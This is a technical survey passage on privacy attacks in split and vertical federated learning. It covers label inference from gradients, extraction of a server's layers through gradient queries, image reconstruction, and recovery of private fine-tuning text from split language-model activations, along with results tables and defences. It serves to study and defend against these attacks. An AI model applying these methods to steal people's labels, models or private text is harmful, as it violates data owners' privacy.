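Fu and colleagues tested two-party training on six datasets. They cut photographs down the middle, gave each party one half, and divided the text and advertising data similarly. In the Breast Histopathology Images (BHI) dataset, each party held different patches of tissue from the same patient. The bottom models were large, such as an 18-layer ResNet for images, and the top models had three or four fully connected layers.

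The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for BHI, where it gives the F1 score × 100. The F1 score combines the share of flagged patches that are cancerous with the share of cancerous patches that the model flags. For CIFAR-100, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the model's top five guesses.

| Dataset | Attacker's labels | Joint model, test | Passive attack, training / test | Active attack, training / test |
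|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 82.80 | 80.24 / 62.99 | 84.84 / 63.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 75.11 | 62.67 / 43.19 | 67.32 / 47.00 |
| CINIC-10 | 40 | 73.69 | 72.06 / 54.40 | 78.18 / 59.95 |
| Yahoo Answers (topics of questions) | 100 | 71.67 | 63.35 / 63.70 | 64.24 / 64.19 |
| Criteo (clicks on adverts) | 100 | 71.32 | 68.28 / 67.85 | 68.79 / 68.30 |
| BHI | 70 | 83.40 | 76.14 / 75.19 | 78.24 / 76.73 |

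With 70 labels, the attack reaches an F1 score of 0.7614 on BHI, well above the score of about 0.44 that an attacker would get by calling every patch cancerous.

### What the trained bottom model contributes

An attacker with 40 labels could also train a classifier without any joint training. Zheng and colleagues therefore define the "bottom model advantage" as the attacker's error when it trains from scratch minus its error when it uses the trained bottom model with the same labels. Fu and colleagues ran this comparison on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture and the same version of MixMatch in both cases.

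| Labels | With the trained bottom model, training / test (%) | From scratch, training / test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.54 / 52.35 | 11.57 / 11.38 |
| 40 | 80.24 / 62.99 | 16.98 / 16.83 |
| 320 | 85.44 / 63.92 | 32.86 / 32.18 |

With 40 labels, the advantage on test images is 46 percentage points. A more capable attacker would probably narrow it, because Fu and colleagues left out the image flips and crops that MixMatch normally uses. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a clustering method that reaches 79% on CIFAR-10 without labels, although it uses whole photographs rather than halves.

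With the trained bottom model and 40 labels, the attack was 17 points more accurate on images from the joint training run than on test images. A weak baseline doesn't explain this gap, which nearly disappeared when the model was trained from scratch. The bottom model must therefore have retained information about the labels of individual training images, which it could only have learned from the gradients the server returned. On Yahoo Answers, Criteo and BHI, training and test scores differed by no more than a point.

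The attack gives the attacker an inference head that does the top model's job, usually less well, but it doesn't recover the top model's weights. The head also computes a different function, because it receives only the attacker's activations, while the top model combines activations from both parties. On CIFAR-10 test images, the accuracies imply that the attacker's network and the joint model agree on between 46% and 80% of inputs.

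### Making the joint model rely on the attacker

In the active attack, the attacker changes how it trains its bottom model. It tries to learn useful features faster than the other party, so that the top model comes to depend on them and sends back gradients that improve them further.

A higher learning rate alone could make the weights overshoot. The attacker therefore scales each weight's update separately by 1 + v/v′, where v is a running average of the weight's gradient and v′ is that average at the previous step. The attacker keeps this factor between 1 and 5. If the average hasn't changed, the factor is 2. If the average has changed sign, which suggests overshooting, the factor drops to 1.

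The active attack scored about 6 points higher than the passive one on CINIC-10, but less than 1 point higher on Yahoo Answers and Criteo. It lowered the joint model's accuracy only slightly, by at most 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, so the label holder would be unlikely to notice. Its advantage was larger when the attacker had few features. With an eighth of the Criteo features, the passive attack hardly worked, while the active one reached about 60%.

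Fu and colleagues also let the honest party use the same optimiser as the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy fell from 84.84% to 82.52%, still better than the passive attack, so part of the gain seems to come from faster training rather than from outcompeting the other party. On CIFAR-100 and BHI, the attack did worse than the passive version.

### Reading labels from gradient signs

Some vertical federated systems have no trainable top model. Each party's bottom model outputs a score for every class, and the server only adds the scores and computes the loss. The attacker receives the gradient for the summed scores. As in UnSplit's label attack, the gradient for each class is its predicted probability, with 1 subtracted only for the correct class. Only the correct class has a negative gradient, so the attacker can read the label directly from the signs. This direct attack was 100%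 accurate on all six datasets.

*Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2024) explains that the gradient's signs reveal less when trainable layers come between the attacker's output and the scores. Suppose the top model multiplies one activation by secret weights v₁ and v₂ to get the scores for two classes. The gradient that returns to the attacker has the sign of v₂ − v₁ for examples of the first class and the opposite sign for examples of the second. The attacker can still sort the examples into two groups but doesn't know which class each group belongs to. With more classes and more activations, the secret weights mix the signs together.

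The direct attack works only on training examples, since inference produces no gradients. But the attacker can use the labels it reads to fine-tune a complete model, which then classifies new examples.

### Four defences on the returned gradients

The server sends the attacker nothing but gradients during training, so Fu and colleagues tested four ways of altering them:

- adding random noise;
- sending only the largest values, called gradient compression;
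- "privacy-preserving deep learning", which picks values at random, adds noise and drops those below a threshold;
- DiscreteSGD, which rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels.

Privacy-preserving deep learning and added noise each worked fairly well against the direct attack. Privacy-preserving deep learning cut the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 38.91%, while the joint model's accuracy stayed at 82.16%. DiscreteSGD rarely changes a gradient's sign, and at its mildest setting the attack was still 97.63% accurate.

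None of the four defenses stopped the active attack without an unacceptable loss of accuracy in the joint model. On CIFAR-10, reducing the attack's accuracy to about 25% also reduced the joint model's accuracy from 81.39% to about 40% with privacy-preserving deep learning, and to about 60% with DiscreteSGD. One moderate level of noise made the attack stronger. Distorting the gradients enough to keep the attacker from learning also keeps the joint model from training, because the label holder needs the attacker's bottom model to produce useful features.

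### The 2026 challenge

In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that bottom models mainly extract features and that the top model connects those features to labels. They call it misleading to describe a trained bottom model's outputs as strongly correlated with the labels, as Liu, Lou and colleagues did in an earlier paper with the same first author. They say model completion looks powerful because researchers test it on data whose natural groups, such as pictures of the ten digits, already match the labels.

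Liu and colleagues' first evidence is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They estimated it between the labels and the output of every layer, for five image datasets and up to 16 passive parties. The estimates generally rose with depth. The highest value in the top model was between 13 and 307 times the highest in the bottom model, and the ratio grew as more parties joined. They call this "model compensation" because each party has fewer features, so the top model has to contribute more to the prediction.

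They also offer a proof that mutual information with the labels must increase from layer to layer. The proof wrongly assumes that the labels depend on the features only through the network, when the labels existed before the network did. A layer computes its output from its input, so it can lose information about the labels but can't add any. For example, suppose the input is two random bits, a and b, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A hidden layer can compute a + b and max(0, a + b − 1), and the next layer gets the label by subtracting twice the second number from the first. The input, the hidden layer and the output all contain exactly one bit of information about the label.

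Depth does change how easily a simple classifier can predict the label. In this example, no linear classifier can predict it from the input, but one can from the hidden layer. The rising estimates probably reflect this. The difference is important for an attacker with few labels, so the measurements remain relevant even though the proof doesn't support them. The proof also makes a sounder point, that combining several parties' features can provide information that no single party has.

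### Changing the task

The second piece of evidence is an experiment that Liu and colleagues call task reassignment. They merged classes so that the labels no longer matched the natural groups in the data, then trained new joint models and attacked them. On MNIST, one new task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Reported accuracy fell from 93.90% on the original task to 18.66% on this one for model completion, and from 85.54% to 17.00% for an attack that clusters the bottom model's outputs.

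Most of this fall comes from how Liu and colleagues rescale the scores. Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two classes and 10% of the time with ten, so they divide the new accuracy by 50% and multiply it by 10%. A perfect attack on odd and even digits would therefore score only 20%. Undoing the rescaling gives model completion an accuracy of 93.3%, almost the same as before.

It is fairer to compare how much of the gap between random guessing and perfect accuracy an attack closes. By that measure, model completion fell from 93% to 87% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 22% to 34% when Liu and colleagues merged the ten classes into five pairs, such as cats with dogs. Some rise is natural, since confusing a cat with a dog no longer counts as a mistake. But the joint model's accuracy stayed at about 61% on this easier task, which suggests that its training was less complete than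 on the original one.

The clustering result is even stronger evidence against the claim that bottom models learn little about labels. Its raw accuracy on odd and even digits averaged 85%, although it varied widely between runs. Odd digits don't naturally look alike, so if the attacker searched for two clusters, as it would for a two-class task, the bottom model must often have learned to separate odd digits from even ones, which it could have learned only from the label holder's gradients. Model completion is weaker evidence because a new head could learn which digits are odd from a bottom model that only recognises shapes.

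Liu and colleagues are right that natural groups can help an attacker a great deal. Jiang and colleagues built an attack that relies on these groups and needs no labelled examples. The attacker clusters its own features, tries different assignments of labels to clusters, and trains a copy of its bottom model with a new head for one round under each assignment. It keeps the assignment whose gradient is closest in direction to the real one. For ten classes there are 3,628,800 assignments, but testing two clusters at a time reduces this to 190. The attack was over 80% accurate on MNIST. When the top model is trainable, the method assumes that the top model's initial weights are all positive, which a label holder could easily avoid. Jiang and colleagues also report that their attack beat model completion by a wide margin, but they gave model completion no labels, so it could only guess.

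### Moving the cut earlier

Liu and colleagues propose moving the cut towards the input, so that the label holder runs more of the network. The table shows attack accuracy in per cent on the original tasks, before and after they moved the cut by three layers. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

| Dataset | Clustering | Model completion |
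|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.72 → 85.54 | 96.46 → 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.93 → 18.66 | 43.22 → 29.20 |
| CINIC-10 | 44.31 → 13.78 | 52.75 → 26.48 |
| SVHN | 72.96 → 20.50 | 83.94 → 64.53 |
| GTSRB | 55.50 → 36.33 | 79.82 → 64.65 |

The earlier cut changed the joint model's accuracy by no more than 1.5 points and also strengthened five other defences. Moving the cut three layers reduced, at best, only clustering on CINIC-10 to random guessing, not attacks in general as claimed. Model completion still labelled about 65% of the house numbers and traffic signs correctly.

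The 2022 papers had already found this effect. When Fu and colleagues gave the attacker only one of the network's 23 layers, the active attack on CIFAR-10 fell to about 18%. On Criteo, with one of six layers, it still reached about 63%. Zheng and colleagues found that an earlier cut helped every defence they tested this way. Liu and colleagues add evidence from more architectures, widths and depths. Their results are more consistent with the 2022 numbers than their criticism is. Fu and colleagues' strongest results came from bottom models that contained most of the network.

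Zheng and colleagues' own defence changes the activations instead of the cut. Normally, a trained bottom model packs examples of the same class close together, so a few labels are enough to locate each class. Their "potential energy loss" pushes these examples apart, like equal electric charges, by adding 1 divided by the angle between the activations of every pair in the same class. This moves the examples towards the boundary with other classes. The label holder has enough labels to learn that boundary, but an attacker with only a few will misplace it. In many of their tests, the attacker did no better than it would have by training from scratch, though the strongest settings also lowered the joint model's accuracy. Because the attacker owns the whole bottom model, it can also attach its head to an earlier layer, where the penalty has less effect. This improved the attack somewhat, but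 the attack remained much weaker than with no defence.

An earlier cut protects the company's labels, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it exposes more of the bank's data. When the bottom model has fewer layers, its activations reveal more about the private features, as in Zhu and colleagues' tests of SDAR.

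## Extracting the server's layers through gradient queries

In model completion, a client adds its own final layers instead of trying to copy the server's. But during training, a client can also probe the server's layers, because the server returns a gradient for any activation and label it receives. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) calls this exchange a gradient query and tests how much an attacker can learn from it.

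In split federated learning, every client receives the averaged client layers, so an attacker that joins as a client knows those layers exactly. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the loss function and the architecture of the server's layers, but not their weights. The server never returns predictions, and they argue that it must withhold them because established methods of stealing a model through its predictions worked very well on their split network, even when the server held many of the layers.

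### What gradients reveal exactly

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied gradient queries for a different reason. A company can explain a model's decision by showing the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w at every input, so a single query reveals the whole model. An attacker who sees only predictions would need 784 queries for a linear model that reads MNIST digits, one per pixel.

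They also give an algorithm for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ·max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

The gradient stays constant until the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off, and then it changes by wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ. The algorithm finds these boundaries by binary search along a random line and records each change. A change shows where a unit switches, but not on which side it is active. For example, the slopes of 2·max(x, 0) and 2·max(−x, 0) both rise by 2 at zero. Milli and colleagues use the network's outputs to determine the signs, and they prove that the recovered network computes the same function as the original. The number of queries depends on the number of hidden units, not the size of the input.

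Li and colleagues conclude that gradients alone can't recover more than one layer, because a client in split federated learning gets no outputs to settle the signs. This doesn't follow, because the gradients in the example distinguish the two functions: one slope goes from 0 to 2 and the other from −2 to 0. More generally, for a ReLU network without biases, f(x) is the gradient at x multiplied by x, so the attacker can calculate the output from the gradient.

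A more serious difficulty is that the server returns the gradient of the loss, not of the output. Suppose the server has one linear layer with weights w, followed by a sigmoid that turns the score into a probability p. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the client gets (p − 1)w if it sends the label 1, and pw if it sends the label 0. Either gradient alone reveals only the direction of w, up to sign. But the client can send the same activation with both labels and subtract the label 1 gradient from the label 0 gradient, which leaves w. If the gradients are (−0.4, 0.2) for label 1 and (1.6, −0.8) for label 0, then w is (2, −1). The second gradient is four times as long as the first, so p is 0.8.

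The client has therefore worked out the prediction that the server withheld. The same method works on deeper networks with more classes. If g꜀ is the gradient for label c, and p꜀ is the server's predicted probability for that class, then with softmax and cross-entropy

Σ p꜀g꜀ = 0.

This holds because each g꜀ comes from applying the same backward calculation to the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted at position c, and the average of those lists, weighted by the probabilities, is zero. A client that sends one activation with each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels can usually solve for the ten probabilities, provided that the server uses the same weights each time and processes each example separately. Li and colleagues don't test this. If it works in practice, a client that is blocked from seeing predictions can still recover each one with ten gradient queries.

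### Five approximate attacks

Li and colleagues train substitute layers instead of solving for the server's weights. All five of their attacks start from the known client layers and add randomly initialised layers with the server's architecture.

- **Craft** needs no data. It starts with random noise and a chosen label, and uses the returned gradients to change the noise until the server's loss is small. It then trains the substitute on these crafted inputs and their labels.
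- **GAN** also needs no data. It trains a generator to produce inputs with a small loss for any chosen label, with an extra term that rewards variety. The generator then supplies the training data. Despite the name, there is no discriminator.
- **GM**, short for gradient matching, needs unlabelled images similar to the victim's. It queries the server with these images under different labels, then trains the substitute to return the same gradients.
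- **Train** needs some of the victim's labelled training images. It trains the substitute on them in the ordinary way and makes no gradient queries.
- **SoftTrain** uses the same images but also queries the server with the wrong labels. It treats classes with similar gradients as similar to each other, and turns this into a "soft" label that gives some weight to every class.

The one-weight network from the first section shows how Craft works. The server's weight is 0.5, and the client sends the activation 6 with the label 5. The gradient is −1, so the client raises the activation until the gradient reaches zero at 10. A substitute weight that turns 10 into 5 must be 0.5. In a deep classifier, many sets of weights would give the crafted inputs a small loss, so the recovered weights are much less certain.

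Li and colleagues tested the attacks on VGG-11, an 11-layer image network that was 91.89% accurate on CIFAR-10. The server's weights stayed fixed, which is roughly what happens when clients fine-tune a pretrained network. The attacks could make up to 100,000 gradient queries. Train and SoftTrain had 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, and GM used images from CIFAR-100. The baseline trains the whole network from scratch on the same 1,000 images, without using the client's layers. Each table cell gives accuracy, then fidelity, in per cent.

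| Attack | 2 server layers | 5 server layers | 8 server layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 91.64 / 98.23 | 83.46 / 86.32 | 35.48 / 36.11 |
| GAN | 91.86 / 98.42 | 84.93 / 87.49 | 18.82 / 18.62 |
| GM | 92.02 / 99.87 | 80.28 / 84.33 | 12.45 / 12.63 |
| Train | 92.05 / 99.29 | 90.82 / 94.84 | 70.28 / 71.79 |
| SoftTrain | 91.99 / 99.10 | 90.48 / 94.67 | 71.32 / 72.45 |
| Baseline | 49.64 / 50.62 | 49.64 / 50.62 | 49.64 / 50.62 |

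With eight layers on the server, the three attacks without training images did worse than the baseline. The comparison is a little unfair because the baseline has 1,000 labelled images, but GM was barely better than random guessing.

The number of queries also affects accuracy. With five server layers and 10,000 queries, Craft reached 76.67% accuracy, GAN 80.57% and GM 65.77%. GM depends on knowing the server's architecture. When Li and colleagues added or removed a layer in the substitute, or changed its width, GM's accuracy fell to between 11% and 18%. Train stayed above 90% in all of these tests.

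### Extraction or transfer

Train is among the most accurate attacks at every depth, yet it never queries the server. Its only information about the server's layers comes indirectly, from client layers that were trained with them. When the server holds two layers, the 42-point gap between Train and the baseline therefore measures the value of the nine layers the attacker received through the protocol. This is transfer learning, and it would work just as well if the server had deleted its layers before the attack.

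Train's high fidelity doesn't necessarily mean that it copied the server's layers. With two server layers, the substitute and the original disagree on only 0.71% of test images. The original is wrong on 8.11%, so the substitute must repeat at least nine in ten of its mistakes. But the two networks share their first nine layers. If those layers already make a cat look like a dog, almost any well-trained final layers will classify it as a dog. Li and colleagues don't report how often two sets of final layers, trained separately on the same client layers, would agree, so we can't tell how much of the fidelity is specific to the server's weights.

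SoftTrain differs from Train mainly in its use of gradients, which improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about one percentage point. The gain was larger on a subset of FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters with 62 classes. With five server layers, SoftTrain was 74.46% accurate, compared with 67.70% for Train and 74.62% for the original network.

The attacks without labelled images are better evidence of extraction because Craft, GAN and GM must learn from the gradients which activations the server assigns to which class. The client layers don't contain this information. With two server layers, GM's substitute disagreed with the original on about 13 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 71 for Train. This result only shows agreement on ordinary photographs, and none of the tests compare the substitute's weights with the server's.

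Li and colleagues also used Train's substitutes to design small changes to images, meant to make the original network give a chosen wrong answer. The changes worked every time with five server layers and 34.2% of the time with eight.

### When the server's weights are changing

In ordinary training, the server updates its layers after each batch, so gradients collected at different times come from different networks. In the one-weight example, one update changes the server's weight to 0.62, and the query that returned −1 now returns about −0.79. The first answer fits a weight of 1/2 or 1/3, and the second fits 0.62 or about 0.21. An attacker that assumes the weight is fixed will find no value that fits both.

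Li and colleagues tested this with ten honest clients. The attacks began at epoch 160 of 200, when the weights were changing more slowly. With five server layers, Craft's accuracy fell to 35.58%, GAN's to 40.03% and GM's to 12.13%. The paper's text gives the attacks' accuracy as around 86% for five layers, but its table gives that figure for two. The queries also lowered the original network's accuracy by 2 to 3 points, which might alert the server.

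The changing gradients did not affect Train. With 5,000 images, it reached 89.86% against five server layers and 78.64% against eight, though the baseline also rose to 72.63%. SoftTrain reached only 56.78% against eight layers, so the gradients made the attack much worse here.

*EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recovered much of the lost accuracy by training the substitute from the first epoch. The inputs that give a small loss change as the server's layers change, so the generator produces more varied training data. The attack also rotates between ten generators and blends their images, along with any real images the attacker has. Against five server layers on CIFAR-10, with no data available to the attacker, accuracy rose from 45.45% for GAN to 81.25% for EMGAN. The early start alone raised it to 74.06%. PCAT also benefits from an early start, but its attacker is the server.

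With 50 real images, EMGAN reached 83.65% and Train 71.71%. With 200 images the gap shrank to 2.5 points, so gradient queries help most when the attacker has very little data. Unrepresentative real images can make the attack worse. When each client had images from only two classes, EMGAN reached 19.49% with 50 real images and 65.47% with none.

### Harder tasks and other networks

The attacks were weaker on CIFAR-100, where the original VGG-11 was 68.64% accurate. With fixed weights and two server layers, GM matched the original. With five server layers, Craft reached 15.4% and GM reached 1.28%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. Train, with 1,000 images, fell more than 20 points short of the original. It had only ten images per class, compared with 100 on CIFAR-10, so the gap may be due to less data per class as well as a harder task.

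On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Train's accuracy was about 10 points below that of the original MobileNetV2 even with only two server layers. ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 also resisted Train better than other networks with a similar share of their layers on the server. However, a network that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to another. Against five server layers of MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, Craft reached only 61.08% accuracy, but GM reached 91.86%, less than 2 points below the original.

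### Making the client layers less useful

Li and colleagues propose L1 regularisation as a defence. It adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the client's weights. This pushes many weights towards zero and limits what the client layers can learn. The table gives results for Train with 1,000 images and five server layers. The last column is the mean squared error when the server reconstructs the client's images, so a higher number means better protection.

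| Penalty | Original accuracy (%) | Stolen accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.71 | 90.23 | 94.73 | 0.0114 |
| 0.00005 | 90.43 | 87.45 | 91.10 | 0.0270 |
| 0.0001 | 88.37 | 82.18 | 86.01 | 0.0239 |
| 0.0002 | 85.00 | 76.45 | 80.78 | 0.0145 |

The strongest penalty lowered the original network's accuracy by 6.7 points and the attacker's by 13.8. The mildest lowered the original's by only 1.3 points and more than doubled the image error, but the attacker's network was still 87% accurate. The defence works against Train without altering the gradients, which supports the view that Train's success comes from the client layers.

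In the EMGAN paper, Li and colleagues criticise this loss of accuracy and suggest withholding gradients instead. An attacker's generated inputs have an unusually small loss, so the server stops returning gradients to a client whose loss is well below the average. This reduced EMGAN's accuracy to 38% when the attacker had no data, but with some real images the attack still reached 75%, about the same as an early-starting substitute without a generator. The defence also fails when honest clients have so little data that their own losses are small. It can't stop the Train attack, which doesn't need the gradients.

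### One cut, two secrets

As in vertical federated learning, moving the cut towards the input weakens the attacks but exposes more of the client's data. On VGG-11, moving from four server layers to five lowered Train's accuracy only from 91.02% to 90.23%, while the error in the server's reconstructed images fell from 0.0217 to 0.0114. With eight server layers, the model is much safer, but Li and colleagues consider this split impractical because the client has only three layers to disguise its data.

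The server's operator wants a shallow cut, to hide as many layers as possible, but the clients want a deep one to protect their data. *The Impact of Cut Layer Selection in Split Federated Learning* (2024) describes deeper cuts as a trade-off between privacy and efficiency, because the client's phone or sensor has to run every layer before the cut.

The EMGAN paper proposes choosing the cut that gives the client the fewest layers while keeping the image error above 0.025. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, that meant six client layers and five server layers. In the 2023 paper, however, the same division had an image error of only 0.0114, which is below the threshold, so a cut that passes this test is safe only against the reconstruction attack the operator tried.

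Newer attacks make that a serious weakness. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) attacks split inference when the server knows the client layers, as it does if they come from a public model. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the attack adjusts the picture so that its activations in the client layers move closer to the ones the server received. The generator has learned what photographs look like, so it can fill in much of the detail that the activations have lost.

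The table compares DRAG with He and colleagues' 2019 method for a server that knows the client layers. The 2019 method assumes only that images are smooth. The target is CLIP-ViT-B/16, a public image model with 12 main layers. The scores are for a version of structural similarity that compares images at several resolutions.

| Client's last layer | 2019 method | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.950 |
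| 6 | 0.689 | 0.903 |
| 9 | 0.496 | 0.797 |
| 12 | 0.388 | 0.674 |

A deeper cut still helps protect the images, but DRAG's reconstructions after nine layers were better than the older method's after six. The test used only 30 photographs, and the result depends on the generator. With a generator trained only on bedrooms, DRAG's score after 12 layers fell to 0.396, about the same as the older method's.

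Qiu and colleagues found a similar improvement with a different kind of generator. Earlier attacks that used a generator mostly adjusted its input. Their attack does this first, then adjusts the signals between the generator's internal blocks, working from the image's overall layout to its fine details. It outperformed earlier attacks, with the widest margins on high-resolution images and on deeper, more complex networks.

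Better reconstruction attacks push the safe cut deeper, so the server has fewer layers to hide. This conflict would ease if the client could protect its data with fewer layers. The EMGAN paper argues that training methods that make activations harder to invert would also protect the model, because the server could keep more of the network. The mildest L1 penalty slightly improved protection of both the data and the model at the same cut.

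## Split language models whose client layers begin as public weights

A client that fine-tunes a language model usually starts from a published checkpoint, a file of weights that anyone can download, and trains it further on private text. The server can download the same file, so it starts with a close copy of the client layers and lacks only the changes made by the private training. A server using UnSplit or PCAT, by contrast, has to build a substitute for the client layers.

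In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an attacker's access "semi-white-box" when the attacker knows the client's architecture and public starting weights but not the client's weights at any later step.

The private change is often small by design. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune, freezes each public weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

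W = W₀ + BA

The client trains only B and A, which together form an adapter. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and B has eight columns, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in W₀.

A server with a slightly wrong copy of the client's layers can still recover the text exactly, because every input must come from a fixed list of tokens. Suppose the client has a single weight, which is 2 in the public model and 2.1 after fine-tuning, and each token is a whole number. For the token 3, the client sends 6.3. A server using the public weight divides by 2, gets 3.15, and rounds to the right token. For the token 12, the server gets 12.6 and wrongly rounds to 13. The attack fails only when fine-tuning shifts the answer more than halfway to another token.

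### Public and trained copies of GPT-2

In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured how much this mismatch hinders an attacker. They split GPT-2, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, after its third or sixth layer and trained it on 128 passages of 32 tokens each. The attacker then tried to recover 256 other passages using either the public weights of the client layers or the client's trained weights. Everything else stayed the same. The researchers repeated the test on ten trained models.

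The attacker observes only the cut. It has neither the server layers nor the labels, so it is weaker than a real server, which has at least its own layers.

1. It runs 32 public passages through its copy of the client layers. It then fits a linear map from each activation back to the embedding of its token, the vector that represents the token inside the model.
2. For each position in a private passage, it applies the map to the observed activation and lists the tokens with the closest embeddings. The results below use lists of 32.
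3. If it can see gradients, it replaces half of each list with tokens that the gradients suggest. The model learns to predict the next token, so the gradient at one position carries information about the token that follows.
4. It builds the passage from left to right. At each position, it runs the candidates through its copy of the client layers and keeps the two partial passages whose activations match best.

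The table gives the percentage of tokens and of whole passages that the attacker recovered, first with the public copy and then with the trained one.

| Client layers | Attacker sees gradients | Tokens, public → trained | Whole passages, public → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 97.39 → 97.81 | 43.13 → 51.41 |
| 3 | Yes | 98.29 → 98.72 | 55.51 → 66.13 |
| 6 | No | 94.20 → 94.81 | 13.71 → 20.23 |
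| 6 | Yes | 97.38 → 98.27 | 37.77 → 58.55 |

Using public weights reduced the share of tokens the attacker recovered by less than one percentage point in every case, but reduced the share of whole passages recovered by between 6.5 and 21 points. A single wrong token means the whole passage is not recovered, so small differences in token accuracy compound over 32 tokens. If errors were independent, getting 97.38% of tokens right would recover 0.9738³², or about 43%, of passages, and getting 98.27% right would recover about 57%.

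At both depths, an attacker with the public weights and the gradients recovered more tokens than one with the exact trained weights and no gradients. With six client layers and the public weights, the gradients added 3.17 points of token recovery (95% interval 2.72 to 3.64). When the attacker received gradients from the wrong passage, recovery fell slightly below the result with no gradients, so the gain comes from the information in the gradients.

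With six client layers, the public copy and the gradients, the attacker got the first token wrong in 2,362 of 5,120 reconstructions, and these errors made up about 55% of all its wrong tokens. No earlier position predicts the first token, so the gradients cannot help with it. In about a third of the first-token errors, the guess differed from the true token only by a leading space. These errors alone limited whole-passage recovery to about 54%. The attacker with the trained copy recovered 58.55% of passages whole, so it must have got more of the first tokens right, which accounts for part of the large gap between the two copies.

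The gap was wider for SipIt, an attack that goes position by position, testing tokens until one's activations match the observed ones. With six client layers, it recovered 95.2% of tokens using the public copy and 98.1% using the trained one.

This tests only light fine-tuning, though. The 128 training passages contain just 4,096 tokens, so the client's weights probably stayed close to the public ones.

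Even so, the results make weight changes a less likely reason that Yao and Li's UnSplit attack on GPT-2 collapsed after one client update. Politis and Pappas's client had trained for longer, and its text was still easy to recover. Yao and Li's search method or the dropout active during their attack more likely caused the collapse.

### Fine-tuning for longer

Qin and colleagues tested the public copy after much more private training. Their attack, BiSR, targets a U-shaped split. In their main tests on LLaMA2-chat-7B, the client held the first six and last five of the model's 32 blocks.

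The server runs its own text through the public copy of the early blocks and trains a decoder to recover the tokens from the activations. It applies this decoder to the client's activations to get a first guess at the private text. It improves the guess using the gradient that the client returns from its final blocks. As in UnSplit's label attack, the server looks for labels that reproduce this gradient, but it uses the public copy of the final blocks instead of a random one. In a language model, recovering the labels also recovers the input. The server then adjusts the guessed embeddings until the public early blocks produce activations like the ones it received.

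To widen the gap between the public and private weights, Qin and colleagues trained the client's blocks on programming tasks before the split fine-tuning began. They scored the recovered text with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The BiSR attack scored 93.22% with no extra training and 95.05% after 24,000 extra steps. It scored 96.49% against Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA2, with LLaMA2's weights as the public copy.

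They call this the "Not-too-far" property, meaning that fine-tuning leaves the features an attacker needs largely unchanged. They report that the norm of the client's adapter (the overall size of the numbers in it) rose from 19.59 to 32.89, as evidence that the client had moved away from the public model. The norm is a poor measure of this because LoRA normally starts with random numbers in matrix A and zeros in matrix B, so the adapter has a sizeable norm before it has changed the model at all. The Vicuna result is better evidence because Vicuna is a thoroughly fine-tuned model.

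TAG, an older attack that uses only gradients, did weaken, falling from about 75% to 70% after the first 4,800 extra steps and then staying there. Qin and colleagues also compared language models with image models and suggested that the property may hold only for language.

The BiSR paper includes a baseline that shows how much the public weights contribute. The baseline used the same kind of decoder and the same training text, but its copy of the early blocks lacked the pretrained weights. On PIQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it scored 32.63%, compared with 82.83% for BiSR's decoder before any refinement. On programming tasks, the difference was much smaller, 60.31% against 65.08%. The baseline's scores are surprisingly high, since a decoder trained on unrelated weights should recover very little from the client's activations. The baseline may have kept the public token embeddings.

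### When the server knows every weight

Fan and Wang's attack, ActInv, assumes that the client has no private weights, not even in its embedding table. The server needs no gradients, text of its own or queries to the client.

ActInv's results on Qwen3 were near-perfect. On Falcon3, it recovered about 92% of the prompt's tokens with the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 99% with the largest (10 billion). The client held five blocks in these tests.

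Fan and Wang cite a proof that a language model almost always gives different activations for different token sequences. They argue that matching the activations perfectly should therefore guarantee perfect recovery of the input. But ActInv searches over arbitrary vectors, most of which don't represent any token, and the proof as they describe it covers only token sequences. The proof also compares inputs that are run through the same weights. If the client has fine-tuned its blocks, a different text could produce the matching activations in the public copy.

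Fan and Wang's results don't show how ActInv would perform against a private adapter. The closest evidence is SipIt's loss of about three points on GPT-2, because SipIt also matches activations. On shortened prompts for Qwen3-8B, ActInv was 99.65% accurate and SipIt was 99.69% accurate. ActInv took 0.78 minutes per prompt and SipIt took 4.92.

### Defending the text

If the weights offer little protection, the client can disguise its activations instead. Fan and Wang tried setting the smallest activations to zero. On the smallest Qwen3 model, removing 70% of the activations cut recall on general questions from about 99% to 61%. They call the effect of removing up to 70% modest. That understates it, although an attacker who recovers 61% of a prompt's tokens can probably still tell what the prompt is about. With half of the activations removed, recall was 99% when the client held two blocks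 and 70% when it held seven.

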